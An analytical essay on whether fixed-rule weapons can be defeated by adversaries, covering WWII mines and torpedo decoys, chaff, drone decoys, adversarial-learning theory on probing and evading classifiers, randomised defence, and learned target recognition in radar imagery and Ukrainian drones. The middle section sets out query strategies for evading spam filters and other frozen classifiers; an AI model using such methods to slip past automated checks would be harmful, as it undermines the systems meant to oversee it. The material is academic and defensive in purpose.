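A single noise-maker might not protect the ship, because the torpedo would probably overshoot it and circle, and at some point might be heading for the ship with the noise-maker behind it. If its hydrophones could barely detect sound from astern, it would then follow the ship. British analysts thought this likely and designed a system called Foxer, with two noise-makers towed side by side about 100 yards apart. The Americans assumed that the torpedo could pick up sound from every direction and thought one noise-maker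 was enough. Prisoners seemed to confirm this when they said the hydrophones were along the torpedo's sides, but the information later proved false.

U-boats first used the torpedo in a battle against two Atlantic convoys on 20–22 September 1943. They sank six merchant ships and three escorts, using the torpedo against at least two of the escorts. Foxer had not yet been issued. Canada started work on its own version on 21 September and tested it at sea the next day, according to Legion Magazine's *GNATs versus CATs*. Days later, Canada was distributing 400 sets. familyheritage.ca's *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs* says development took five days, while Gregory, in *Surface Ships defences*, says Foxer became available within two weeks of the first attack.

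These devices redirected the torpedo toward a piece of clashing metal 200 yards behind the ship. They worked before anyone had settled how the torpedo detected sound. Keeping the details of a rule secret does little to protect it if an adversary can build a decoy from the general principle alone.

A towed noise-maker, used against homing torpedoes, made an escort less manoeuvrable, interfered with its sonar and gave a submarine early warning of its approach. In a secret report of November 1943, the Anti-Submarine Warfare Division, Navy Office, Melbourne, was more optimistic about the sonar and expected interference mainly towards the stern. A captain could instead slow from 15 knots to seven, which cut the torpedo's homing range to about a fifth but made the ship an easier target for ordinary torpedoes.

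It is hard to say how well the noise-makers worked. Legion Magazine quotes a Canadian telegraphist who saw a torpedo hit the gear behind the frigate Waskesiu in April 1944 and explode without damaging the ship. Gregory's personal website, citing German records, gives 77 hits from 464 acoustic torpedoes fired, or 17 percent. Published totals differ, and a total for the whole war does not separate ships that towed a noise-maker from ships that didn't.

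The Germans knew even less. They claimed to have sunk 12 escorts in the September battle, four times the real number, so the people who would have had to fix the rule believed it was working very well. A torpedo that learned from its crews' reports would have had the same problem, because the reports were wrong.

### Chaff, silent radars and decoy drones

Radar depends on an equally simple assumption, that a strong echo comes from something solid. In July 1943 British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped clouds of metallised paper strips, which returned so many echoes that German operators could not pick out the aircraft. The British had the method by 1942 but held it back for more than a year because they feared that Germany would use it against them. The Germans adapted by letting night fighters hunt more freely by sight, and later by introducing radar on a wavelength that the strips then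 in use did not affect. Phalanx relies on the same kind of measurement, though at Hamburg people aimed the guns and flew the fighters, so no autonomous weapon was fooled.

Missiles that home on radar have the opposite weakness, since the target can stop transmitting. During the Vietnam War, North Vietnamese crews learned to switch off their radars when they suspected that an American Shrike missile was coming, which required no new equipment. American engineers responded with later missiles that stored the radar's last known position.

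Switching off the radar also only partly defeated the missile. An air-defence radar that is off cannot guide anything at passing aircraft, so the attacker gets much of what he wanted without hitting it. Redirection is still the greater danger with such weapons, though people can attack the wrong radar too. Scharre reports that a day after Patriot shot down the British Tornado in 2003, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, destroying the radar but killing nobody.

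In the war in Ukraine, Russia sends cheap unarmed drones, some of them little more than foam and plywood, among its armed ones. These decoys draw fire and use up the defenders' interceptors. If a battery has 20 interceptors and each destroys its target, it can stop ten armed drones. But if 30 decoys that look the same on radar fly with them, the 20 shots will destroy only five armed drones on average, and the other five will get through. The result is the same whether a fixed rule or a human crew chooses the targets. Better software would help only if the sensors can measure some difference between armed drones and decoys. If they can't, the defenders need cheaper ammunition.

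### How long "eventually" took

The intervals below run from the first clear sign of a weapon or countermeasure to the other side's response. Their length depends on what counts as a response, because an order, a working device and a protected fleet can be months apart.

| What one side introduced | How the other side replied | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mine, evident in October 1939 | Britain ordered degaussing for all ships, November 1939 | Under two months |
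| New magnetic sweeps, on trial from January 1940 | Germany changed the mines' polarity, May 1940 | About four months |
| Degaussing, ordered in November 1939 | Germany laid much more sensitive mines, from 1941 | Over a year |
| Acoustic mine, October 1940 | Britain fitted hammer sweeps widely by the end of the year | Under three months |
| Acoustic torpedo, September 1943 | Canada and Britain issued towed noise-makers | Days to two weeks |
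| Radar-directed air defence | Britain used chaff, July 1943, having had it ready in 1942 | Over a year, by choice |

So "eventually" meant weeks or months once a weapon was in heavy use against a capable navy, which supports the critics' prediction. But the shortest intervals make the defenders look faster than they were, because they leave out earlier research. The Canadians needed only days in September 1943 partly because the Allies had been studying the problem since early that year, and the British had spent two years on degaussing before they needed it. An adversary without such laboratories might take much longer.

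In the mine war, Germany fixed its mines more slowly than Britain found ways to counter them. One reason may be that Germany first had to find out that degaussing and sweeping worked, and the mines sent back no information. The loss of another British mine-destroying ship off Le Havre in May 1940 gave the Germans an insight into the technology.

People made all of these changes. German engineers altered the mines that had not yet been laid, while those already on the seabed kept their old settings. The changes were a lower threshold, a counter, a delay and a different sensor, all of which fit easily into a fixed rule set. None of them required a weapon that learns, though the mine war shows that somebody has to keep changing the rules.

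These cases also give little evidence that circumventing a weapon's rule makes the weapon dangerous to bystanders. Degaussed ships survived, swept mines exploded in empty water, and torpedoes chased metal bars. The mines did plenty of harm to bystanders without being tricked, because their rule had no condition for nationality. The first ship that a mine sank in this war was a trawler from neutral Denmark.

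### The rules that held

A weapon can stay useful after its enemies learn how to counter it. The contact mine, which explodes when a ship strikes it, is the clearest example. Minesweepers cleared more than 28,000 mines in the First World War, so navies knew how to deal with them by 1918. But mines had sunk around 586 Allied ships, and navies had lost 214 minesweepers clearing them. Navies went on laying contact mines in the next war. By the end of April 1940 the British had swept 313 moored mines in home waters, compared with 91 magnetic ones. Contact mines stayed useful because sweeping was slow, dangerous work that crews had to repeat wherever there might be mines. Magnetic mines and acoustic torpedoes likewise forced the Allies to fit coils, tow noise-makers and slow down, even where these weapons sank nothing.

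The record is also a biased sample. Historians write about contests in which each side adapts to the other, and they have little to describe when nobody managed to beat a rule or when a weapon never met a determined enemy. The cases above therefore cannot show what share of fixed rules fail. Estimating that share would require a list of all the fixed-rule weapons that adversaries tried to defeat, with how long each one remained effective.

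Failed countermeasures are also easy to miss. The Allies considered firing machine guns into the water to confuse the acoustic torpedo, but rejected the idea because the torpedo's circuits would probably average out such short bursts. Even successful countermeasures can go unrecorded. The American analysts complained that they mostly detected only the torpedoes that hit ships, so a noise-maker that diverted a torpedo might never appear in the figures.

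Peacetime testing does not show whether a fixed rule will hold up against an adversary trying to defeat it. Ilachinski pointed out in 2017 that the Pentagon tested systems in closed, scripted environments and made no provision for adaptive adversaries, even though its own directive mentions them. A rule that has passed only scripted trials may be a good one, but it has not yet faced an opponent.

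## When a known rule can be exploited: the mathematics

In the mine and torpedo contests, "eventually" meant weeks or months. Computer scientists have studied the same question by counting how many times an adversary must test a rule before he can get around it. Game theorists have asked what a defender can still guarantee when the adversary already knows the rule. Their results support the argument against fixed rules under certain conditions, which a defender can avoid without using a weapon that learns.

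### Ten observations

Suppose an adversary knows that the toy air-defence gun has a speed limit somewhere between 0 and 1,024 m/s. He flies a target drone at 512 m/s. If the gun fires, the limit is below 512, and if it doesn't, the limit is 512 or higher. Either result rules out half the range, and he next tests the middle of what remains. Because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten flights narrow the range to 1 m/s. If the real limit were 250 m/s, he would fly at 512, 256, 128, 192, 224, 240, 248, 252, 250 and 251 m/s, and would lose four drones.

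In general, the number of tests is log₂(G/η), rounded up, where G is the initial range and η is the precision the adversary wants. Doubling the precision takes one more test. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) give this formula in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* and note that no other method needs fewer tests in the worst case.

An adversary needs more flights if drones are expensive. If he can lose only one, he must start at the lowest speed and go up 1 m/s at a time, which could take 1,023 flights. If he can lose two, 45 are enough. Errors in the gun's speed measurement would add to these numbers, because the gun would fire inconsistently at speeds close to the limit and he would have to repeat those flights. He may also wrongly conclude that a drone was under the limit when the gun was only out of ammunition. But he seldom needs to know the limit to within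 1 m/s. Once a drone has survived at 128 m/s, he has a way past the gun, and he needs later flights only to learn how much faster he can go.

### Rules with many conditions

A real rule has more than one condition, so the adversary has more to find out. Lowd and Meek (2005) studied this problem for spam filters in *Adversarial Learning*. Their spammer has a message he wants to send, and he knows one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. He looks for the smallest change that gets his message through, measured perhaps by the number of words changed, without trying to reconstruct the whole filter. Lowd and Meek assume that he knows which features the filter measures, that he can test any combination of them, that he always sees the result, and that the filter stays the same while he works.

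If a rule is a list of yes-or-no conditions joined by "and", the adversary can learn it with one test per feature. He takes something that the rule catches, changes one feature at a time, and notes which changes stop the rule from catching it. With 20 features, he needs only 20 tests, even though there are more than a million possible combinations.

Other logical rules resist this. Lowd and Meek describe one that blocks everything except two exact combinations of features. An adversary who knows one combination can find the other, which would suit it better, only by a lucky guess or by trying a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of features, up to about a million for 20 features. A secret identification code protects friendly aircraft in much the same way. In a weapon, though, such a rule would fire at everything except those two combinations, so it is hard to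 evade but dangerous to everybody without the code. A rule that ends "in all other cases, hold fire" can be evaded by almost any change, but few objects set it off by accident.

Many classifiers add up a score instead. Suppose a gun gives an object one point for every 100 m/s of speed and three points for every 10 degrees of dive, and fires at anything above nine points. A missile diving at 20 degrees and 600 m/s scores 12. To get through, it has to fly 300 m/s slower or dive 10 degrees less steeply, and the adversary will choose whichever weakens the attack less. Lowd and Meek proved that, for continuous measurements like these, a polynomial number of tests is enough for him to get as close as he likes to the least damaging change that works. A polynomial number grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, not exponentially. With yes-or-no features that are all equally damaging to change,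 he can get through by changing at most twice the minimum number of features. He can do this even though he may be unable to work out the whole classifier. Deciding whether a given feature ever matters is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for it.

A polynomial number of test messages can still be large. To try out their method, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and had a simulated spammer change words drawn from a list. More than half the time, the disguised messages cost no more than 17 percent above the minimum. But the median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. In 16 percent of the runs against one filter and 28 percent against the other, the method could not start because swapping words in the body of the message did not change the result. Lowd and Meek had designed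 the method to be easy to analyse, and expected that knowledge of the subject would considerably reduce the number of tests. A navy could not test a ship's defences the way a spammer tests a filter, because even 9,000 tests would mean firing 9,000 missiles at the ship to see which ones it shoots down.

Simple weapons also favour the adversary more than spam filters do, because they measure a handful of things, not thousands of words. Nelson and colleagues' results show how much this matters for any classifier in which either the region that triggers it or the region that does not is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in the region never leaves it. A rule with a minimum and a maximum for each measurement qualifies, because its triggering region is a box. If the adversary's effort adds up across features, he can always escape a convex triggering region with the least effort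 by changing only one feature. So he tests each feature in both directions, and after each round he narrows the range in which the minimum effort can lie. With 20 features and ten rounds, he needs at most 400 tests.

The result changes if he measures an alteration as a straight-line distance. Small changes to many features at once may then be cheaper than one big change, and there are far more directions to check. Nelson and colleagues proved that to come within a fraction ε of the minimum, he may need at least

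((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

tests, where D is the number of features. For ε = 0.1, this is about seven million tests with 20 features but only six with four. Even with 20 features, a few hundred tests would get him to within about four and a half times the minimum. So the theorem can deny him the cheapest evasion, but it doesn't stop him from finding one he can afford.

The adversary can do all this without reconstructing the classifier's boundary, much as the Allies built their noise-makers without knowing the acoustic torpedo's exact design. The mathematics also applies to redirection if we swap the labels. The adversary then starts with something the weapon ignores and looks for the smallest change that makes the weapon fire.

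None of these results gives learned models an advantage over written rules. Nelson and colleagues treat the classifier as a fixed function, regardless of how it was produced. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a more general result by Vorobeychik and Li that if an algorithm can learn a classifier efficiently, an adversary can also reverse-engineer it efficiently. This kind of search has worked in practice against frozen models, even Go programs that play better than any human.

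The theorems rest on assumptions that may not hold in war. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary may get noisy answers, may know only some of the features, and can test only real objects, not arbitrary combinations of measurements. For example, the ship counters in German mines made a sweeper's tests unreliable. Both papers also leave open the case that critics of fixed rules care about most, in which people keep retraining the classifier or it adapts while the adversary is testing it.

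### A thousand rounds

Another part of the theory deals with predictors that adapt. Its simplest model is a game of 1,000 rounds. In each round, a predictor guesses 0 or 1, which could stand for "decoy" and "missile", and the adversary sets the right answer.

If the predictor is deterministic and the adversary knows how it works, he calculates its next guess and makes the opposite answer the right one. The predictor is then wrong in all 1,000 rounds.

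This happens even if the predictor learns. One such predictor counts the errors that "always 0" and "always 1" would have made so far and copies whichever has made fewer, choosing 0 when they are tied. The adversary sets the answers to 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. In the first round the predictor guesses 0 and is wrong. "Always 1" now has the better record, so the predictor guesses 1 and is wrong again. It keeps switching one round too late and fails 1,000 times, while each constant prediction fails only 500 times. The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* has a similar example and credits Hannan with a simple repair, adding a little random noise to the error counts before picking the lower one.

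A better method gives each constant prediction a weight and picks between them at random, in proportion to the weights. Whenever one of them is wrong, the method multiplies its weight by a number slightly below one, which for a game of this length is about 0.93. The predictor therefore leans towards whatever has worked without ever committing to it. According to a theorem in the textbook, its expected number of errors exceeds that of the best constant prediction by at most

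√((T/2) ln N)

where T is the number of rounds and N the number of predictions it chooses between. With T = 1,000 and N = 2, this comes to 18.6, or about 19 errors. The theorem makes no assumption about how the adversary picks the answers. As Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, explain for this kind of analysis, the expectation is only over the predictor's own random choices.

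The adversary may know the method, the current weights and every earlier guess, but he must not see the current random draw before he sets the answer. If he does, he can choose the opposite of each guess and win every round. For a weapon, the random numbers therefore have to stay secret even if the rules don't. They will not be secret if the enemy captures one munition and finds that the others generate the same sequence.

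The bound is also a fairly modest guarantee. It limits the learner's errors relative to the best option on its list, and that option may be bad. Against the alternating sequence, the limit is about 519 expected errors in 1,000 rounds. Tossing a coin every round, with no learning, gives 500 expected errors against any sequence, so the protection against a clever adversary comes from randomness. Learning helps when one answer is much more common than the other. If 900 of the 1,000 objects are missiles, always answering "missile" produces 100 errors, the learner averages at most about 119, and coin tossing still averages 500.

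Few weapons meet the same opponent 1,000 times. Over ten rounds, the permitted excess is nearly two errors, or 19 percent of the rounds, compared with 1.9 percent over 1,000. The model also counts every error equally and lets later successes offset early mistakes, but no one would judge a weapon that had killed bystanders that way. The learner must also find out the right answer after each round, so reports as mistaken as those of the U-boat crews would mislead it.

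### A strategy that works even when known

A fixed rule can remain safe even when the enemy knows it. The argument against fixed rules depends on the opposite assumption, but a simple game provides a counterexample. A base has two approaches and enough forces to guard only one at a time. The defender loses 4 if the enemy attacks the first approach while it is unguarded, 1 if the enemy attacks the second while it is unguarded, and nothing if the enemy attacks a guarded approach.

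Suppose the defender guards the first approach with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The defender then loses 4(1 − p) on average from an attack on the first and p from an attack on the second. These losses are equal when p = 0.8, and each is then 0.8. Even if the defender publishes this plan and never changes it, an attacker can do no better than 0.8 on average, as long as he doesn't know where the guards are on the day he attacks.

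A defender who always guards the first approach loses 1 each time to an attacker who knows this, so randomising saves only 0.2 on average. It also raises the largest possible loss from 1 to 4, because it leaves the first approach unguarded one time in five. A defender who wants the lowest average loss should randomise, but one who wants a firm limit on the harm should not. For weapons, a firm limit is often more important. Randomising would help more if the approaches mattered equally. If an unguarded attack on either did damage of 4, a known fixed guard would lose 4 every time and a random one would lose 2 on average.

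The guarantee also depends on the designer having listed every approach. If he missed a third, where an attack causes a loss of 3, nobody ever guards it. An attacker who finds it causes that loss every time, and the expected loss is no longer limited to 0.8. If the designer had known about all three, he could have guarded the first with probability 4/7 and the third with probability 3/7, left the second open, and held the expected loss to 12/7, or about 1.7. A learner that chose only between guarding the first two approaches would also leave the third unguarded, since its bound compares it only with the options on its list. After the first attack, however, the defenders know where it came from and can rewrite the plan themselves.

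Police at Los Angeles International Airport applied this kind of reasoning in August 2007, when they began using a program called ARMOR to randomise checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols, according to *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. The program models a game in which the defender commits to a set of probabilities and the attacker then responds, and it allows for uncertainty about the type of attacker. Terrorists can exploit any predictable pattern in security, according to an abstract from NCJRS, a US government library on criminal justice. An interviewee in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* said that the threat of most concern at the time was a vehicle bomb, and that the system was meant to defeat any surveillance before an attack.

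ARMOR's use shows that an organisation can run a randomised plan for years. It provides little evidence of how many attacks the plan prevented, because attacks on airports are rare anyway. ARMOR randomises only where officers and dogs go. Officers still decide what to do about a suspicious car, and they can adjust or override the schedule.

### Randomising, hiding or completing the rules

The argument from circumvention holds for rules that are deterministic, observable and incomplete. The weapon must respond to a given input in the same way each time, the adversary must be able to find out how it responds, and the adversary must be able to practically produce some input that gets the wrong response. A defender can weaken the argument by removing any of these conditions, without making the weapon learn.

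Randomising is the easiest option to analyse but the hardest to accept in a weapon. If the toy gun draws a new speed limit at random between 200 and 300 m/s for each object, an enemy flying at 240 m/s can no longer be sure of getting through, because the gun will fire at him 40 percent of the time. But it will fire just as often at a friendly jet flying at that speed with a broken transponder. The gun's commander cannot know in advance whether it will fire, which conflicts with the legal demand that people be able to foresee an attack's effects. Investigators could not reproduce an accident without a record of the draw. Testing is also harder. One trial shows what a deterministic program does with a given input, but testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that a random program errs less than once in 1,000.

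Commanders can avoid most of these problems by keeping the attack rule fixed and randomising where a weapon patrols, when its radar transmits, or which of two batteries is switched on. They could also let the weapon randomly skip some permitted targets, which would make the rule harder to probe without allowing any attack the rule forbids. In missile defence, though, any missile left alone may hit the people the system protects.

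Secrecy is an attempt to remove the second condition. It can work for a while when the adversary has few chances to test the weapon, and the large numbers in the spam experiment suggest that limiting tests can matter a lot. But a weapon reveals part of its rule every time it fires, and a captured one may reveal the rest. Secrecy also hurts the owner's side, because allied pilots need to know what a battery will treat as a missile, and reviewers cannot check conditions they have never seen. A sensible compromise is to keep only a small part secret and change it often, as air forces do with identification codes. The risk is that a battery will not have the right codes, as happened with the Patriot battery in 2003.

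Completing the rules means closing every gap that the adversary could use and still achieve his aim. It does not require a rule for every conceivable object. Lowd and Meek measure a classifier's weakness by its minimal adversarial cost, the lowest cost of any input that gets past it. Nelson and colleagues allow some features to have infinite cost because the adversary cannot change them and still get what he wants. A mortar shell's path is nearly such a feature. The defence recognises the shell by its path, which also brings it down on the base, so anyone who changes the path enough to fool the defence will probably miss. An enemy can know a rule like this in full and gain little from it. Such rules suit only a narrow job, however, since few targets on land have a feature that an enemy can't disguise without giving up the attack.

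Critics who think that no fixed rule set could ever be complete can appeal to a much older principle, the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. It concerns any controller that tries to keep a system in an acceptable state while disturbances push it around. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

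V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the controller's responses and V(E) that of the outcomes, each measured as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. K is buffering, which absorbs disturbances without any response. Suppose there are 16 kinds of attack, four possible responses and no buffering. In base-2 logarithms, V(E) is then at least 4 − 2 = 2, so there are at least four different outcomes, even if only one of them is acceptable. Because the possible disturbances are unlimited, Principia Cybernetica Web advises giving a controller as much variety as possible, which sounds like the critics' argument.

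The law supports them less than it seems to. Principia Cybernetica Web itself warns that the popular version, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as its surroundings, is false in general because it leaves out K, the buffering. It gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment though it can only increase or decrease its random movements. Empty sea around a ship is a buffer too, since many wrong shots land there harmlessly. The law also concerns how many responses a controller has, and a gun that can only fire or hold fire has two, with or without learning. Learning may improve how the gun matches those responses to the objects it detects, but an engineer may do the same by adding a condition to the rules.

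## What learned perception can do that written rules cannot

An engineer writing a rule to identify a tank at the edge of a wood in drone footage will struggle to find a measurement that works as well as speed does for missiles at sea. Soldiers can recognise the tank, but they can't explain how in a form that a computer could apply. Learned perception avoids this problem because engineers supply examples of tanks instead of a description.

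### Why a description of a tank fails

Suppose engineers describe a tank as a box seven metres long and three and a half metres wide, with a turret on top and a long gun barrel. From the front, the length isn't visible and the barrel looks like a small circle. A tree may hide the turret. A tank that has lost a track or carries a home-made cage against drones has a different outline, and a camouflage net may leave it with no clear outline. A lorry with a crane, however, might meet most of the conditions.

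Template matching uses stored pictures of each target instead of a description in words. The software compares a new image with every stored picture and reports the best match if it is good enough. Suppose each picture has 100 light or dark cells, and the software requires 80 of them to match. A tank in the open matches the stored tank picture in 92 cells, and a lorry matches it in 76. If branches then cover 40 of the tank's cells, about 55 of the other 60 will still match, along with perhaps 20 of the covered ones by chance. The total of about 75 is lower than the lorry's score, so no threshold can accept the partly covered tank and reject the lorry.

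More pictures help, but the number needed grows quickly. For a single model of tank, undamaged and in the open, one picture for every 5 degrees around the vehicle makes 72 pictures. Taking each of those from four heights brings the total to 288, and repeating the full set for 12 turret positions brings it to 3,456.

Much of the research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes gathered along an aircraft's path into a picture of the ground and works at night and in any weather. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists the problems a recogniser has to handle in these pictures, including changes of pose, moving parts, grainy noise, objects in the way, and layover, in which the tops of tall objects appear shifted towards the radar.

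### From examples to a score

To build a learned recogniser, people first label images "tank", "lorry" and so on. The model is a long formula, often with millions of adjustable numbers, that turns an image into a score between 0 and 1 for each label. During training, a program feeds in an image, compares the scores with the correct label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A common measure of the error is −ln(s), where s is the score for the correct label. If a picture of a tank scores 0.60 for "tank", the error is 0.51, and an adjustment that raises the score to 0.70 cuts the error to 0.36. The program repeats this for thousands of images, usually many times over. Engineers then test the model on images they left out of training.

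If the training examples include tanks behind trees, the model can learn to give a high score to a few wheels and part of a turret, even if nobody listed that combination. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, points out that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, can make distinctions that a human trainer could not express as an algorithm. But people may struggle to work out why the model gave a particular score.

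A person still has to choose the threshold, such as 0.9, above which the software treats the object as a tank. As with radar echoes, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. Only tests can establish what proportion of images that score 0.94 show tanks, because the score is not the probability that the label is right. That proportion may change with the surroundings.

### Radar tests in unfamiliar surroundings

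For more than 25 years, researchers have compared radar recognition systems on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. According to *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), a Sandia National Laboratory sensor collected the images from all around the vehicles. In the standard test, networks train on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal, and they now correctly classify about 99 percent of images taken at 15 degrees.

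In the single-author preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) examined how much of that score comes from the vehicles. Shaya trained and tested one modern network on whole images, on images with the vehicle blanked out, and on images with everything except the vehicle blanked out. Shaya also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset covering 40 models of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. In the hardest test, the network trained on images from sandstone and bare soil and then classified vehicles among factories, city streets and woodland. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

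| Test | Guessing | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 10 | 99.1 | 74.9 | 98.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 2.5 | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 2.5 | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 |

The network could usually identify an MSTAR vehicle from the background alone. The ground around each type of vehicle looked different, and the network learned those differences during training. They were misleading in new scenes, and the network did better when Shaya removed the background. A second network, which other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more and got only 16.8 percent right in the new scenes.

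These results do not favour templates. According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods of the time also owed high MSTAR scores to the background. Shaya tested only learned networks, so the study doesn't show whether template matching would have handled the change of scene better or worse. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the newer dataset, describes a general move from hand-made features to deep learning, but adds that unfamiliar conditions remain a significant challenge. The accuracy figures may also understate how well the networks would work in a weapon. The tests count confusing two models of car, or a car with a lorry, as an error, but a weapon looking for tanks might be unaffected by either mistake.

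The viewing angle matters about as much as the scene. In another experiment, Shaya trained the network on 230 images of each model and varied the radar angles. At angles used in training, the network usually got more than 80 percent right. Average accuracy fell to 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help, though Shaya notes that more images at every angle might.

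A third experiment is the most worrying for weapons. Shaya trained the network on images of 30 models at the test angle and of the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network then recognised 9 percent of the test pictures of those ten, compared with 22 percent when it had trained on no images of any model at the test angle. It labelled nearly 90 percent of the pictures of those ten as one of the 30. An army might well have many steep-angle images of enemy vehicles and none of the local buses, and its recogniser could then label the buses as enemy vehicles. A written rule can end with "in all other cases, hold fire", but this network had no label for "unknown". Shaya calls such errors confident but doesn't report the network's confidence scores, so a minimum score for accepting a label might have caught some of them.

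Shaya's suggested remedy is itself a written rule. The system always has the angle of its own image, so it can calculate how far that angle is from the angle of the nearest training image of each model and refer the image to a human analyst when the gap is large.

### Drones that fly on without a radio link

The largest military trial of learned perception has been in Ukraine, mostly on first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot steers an FPV drone using video from its camera and crashes it into the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before impact. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

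*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how onboard guidance gets around jamming. With a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot finds a truck on the video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around it. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline. The module costs about $50 to $100. If the pilot locks on from outside the jammer's range, the drone no longer needs the radio link. A drone flying at 25 m/s crosses 300 metres in 12 seconds, so the software has to track the truck only for that long.

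Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. These figures come from several interviewees in Ukrainian military organisations and companies who agreed that they were correct, not from a trial, and companies that sell such systems have an interest in high numbers. Bondar also concludes that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits only the top of the starting range, since a rise from 10 to 70 percent would be sevenfold. The starting rate is also uncertain. Operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives 20 to 50 percent as typical, based on fragmentary Ukrainian data. Compared with a pilot who already hits half the time, autonomous navigation would improve results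 by only about half.

In a more controlled test in 2026, seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. A drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six manufacturers passed by hitting at least twice. This shows that the technology works on a test range, but doesn't establish how often. If every drone had a 60 percent chance of hitting on each attempt, six or more of the seven would pass almost a quarter of the time. The ministry's announcement does not mention jamming. It also reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, but this could be due to more drones as well as better ones.

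The evidence for better guidance is still fairly strong, because the mechanism is simple and armies keep buying it. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. But a hit rate measures how often a drone reaches the object the pilot picked, and following a truck the pilot has already picked is much easier than deciding whether it is a legitimate target. Under the American directive, a drone used this way is semi-autonomous. Russia's Tyuvik drones appear to work similarly. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), their developers say that operators determine the targets before the drones strike on their own.

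Other systems do more of the identification themselves. Software from ZIR identifies infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and locks on from a kilometre away. CSIS is inconsistent about how well this kind of software resists deception. It says in its summary that AI counters decoys and camouflage, but later lists both among the things that confuse recognition algorithms. It gives no test results for either claim.

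Longer flights leave the operator with less control. RSIS (2026) describes drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres that home in on their targets semi-autonomously, and reports 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, according to analysts. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a drone that an operator guides to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target by itself. If it then attacks without further approval, it is an autonomous weapon. The expert warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. The RSIS figure counts strikes on military lorries, so it does not show how often the drones targeted civilian ones.

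### Signals that nobody has listed

Electronic warfare systems have the same problem recognising signals that image recognisers have with pictures. A jammer on an aircraft typically compares each radar signal with a library of known radars, using measurements such as frequency, pulse length and the time between pulses. It then applies the countermeasure engineers have stored for the matching radar. A radar that changes its pulse pattern may match nothing in the library, or it may match the wrong entry and trigger a countermeasure that doesn't work.

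Learned methods try to handle unfamiliar radar signals in two ways. A model trained on many radars can classify a new signal by its resemblance to known ones, for example judging from the pulse pattern that the radar has switched from searching to tracking. The jammer can also use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to find which countermeasures make the radar lose track. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Weapons Systems* (Chakour, 2022), a review for the US Department of Defense, calls this field cognitive electronic warfare, which includes identifying signals, jamming them, and protecting one's own equipment from jamming. Armed forces publish little about how well any of this works in combat.

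Zvook, a Ukrainian system that detects aircraft by sound, is a better example of what a learned library can do. It uses microphones and a learned model to distinguish drones, helicopters and cruise missiles from cars and birds. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's team needs about a week, according to CSIS, to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then updates all the stations remotely. So the learned model also can't identify a new threat properly until people add to it, using recordings instead of written measurements.

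Some of the defenses against jamming in Ukraine involved no learning. Older drones from the American company Skydio used fixed frequencies, and Russian jammers easily disrupted them. Early in the summer of 2024, another American company, Shield AI, sent drones that dealt with jamming mainly by hopping between frequencies and transmitting at higher power.

Electronic warfare is also where learning during a mission seems easiest to defend, because a jammer's errors don't select anyone for attack, though they may lead to the loss of the aircraft it protects. A weapon that learned by trying out different targets would be experimenting on people.

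### Would better recognition spare civilians?

Hua argues that learning weapons could comply with the law better than people do, because they could process large amounts of data quickly and engineers might one day program them to minimise civilian harm. Requiring human approval before every attack might then lead to more civilian deaths, Hua concludes, but the argument is about a future weapon that Hua accepts would be hard to predict and understand. A more modest version of the argument requires only better recognition. Some civilians die because soldiers mistake them for combatants, and a recogniser that made fewer of these mistakes could save some of them.

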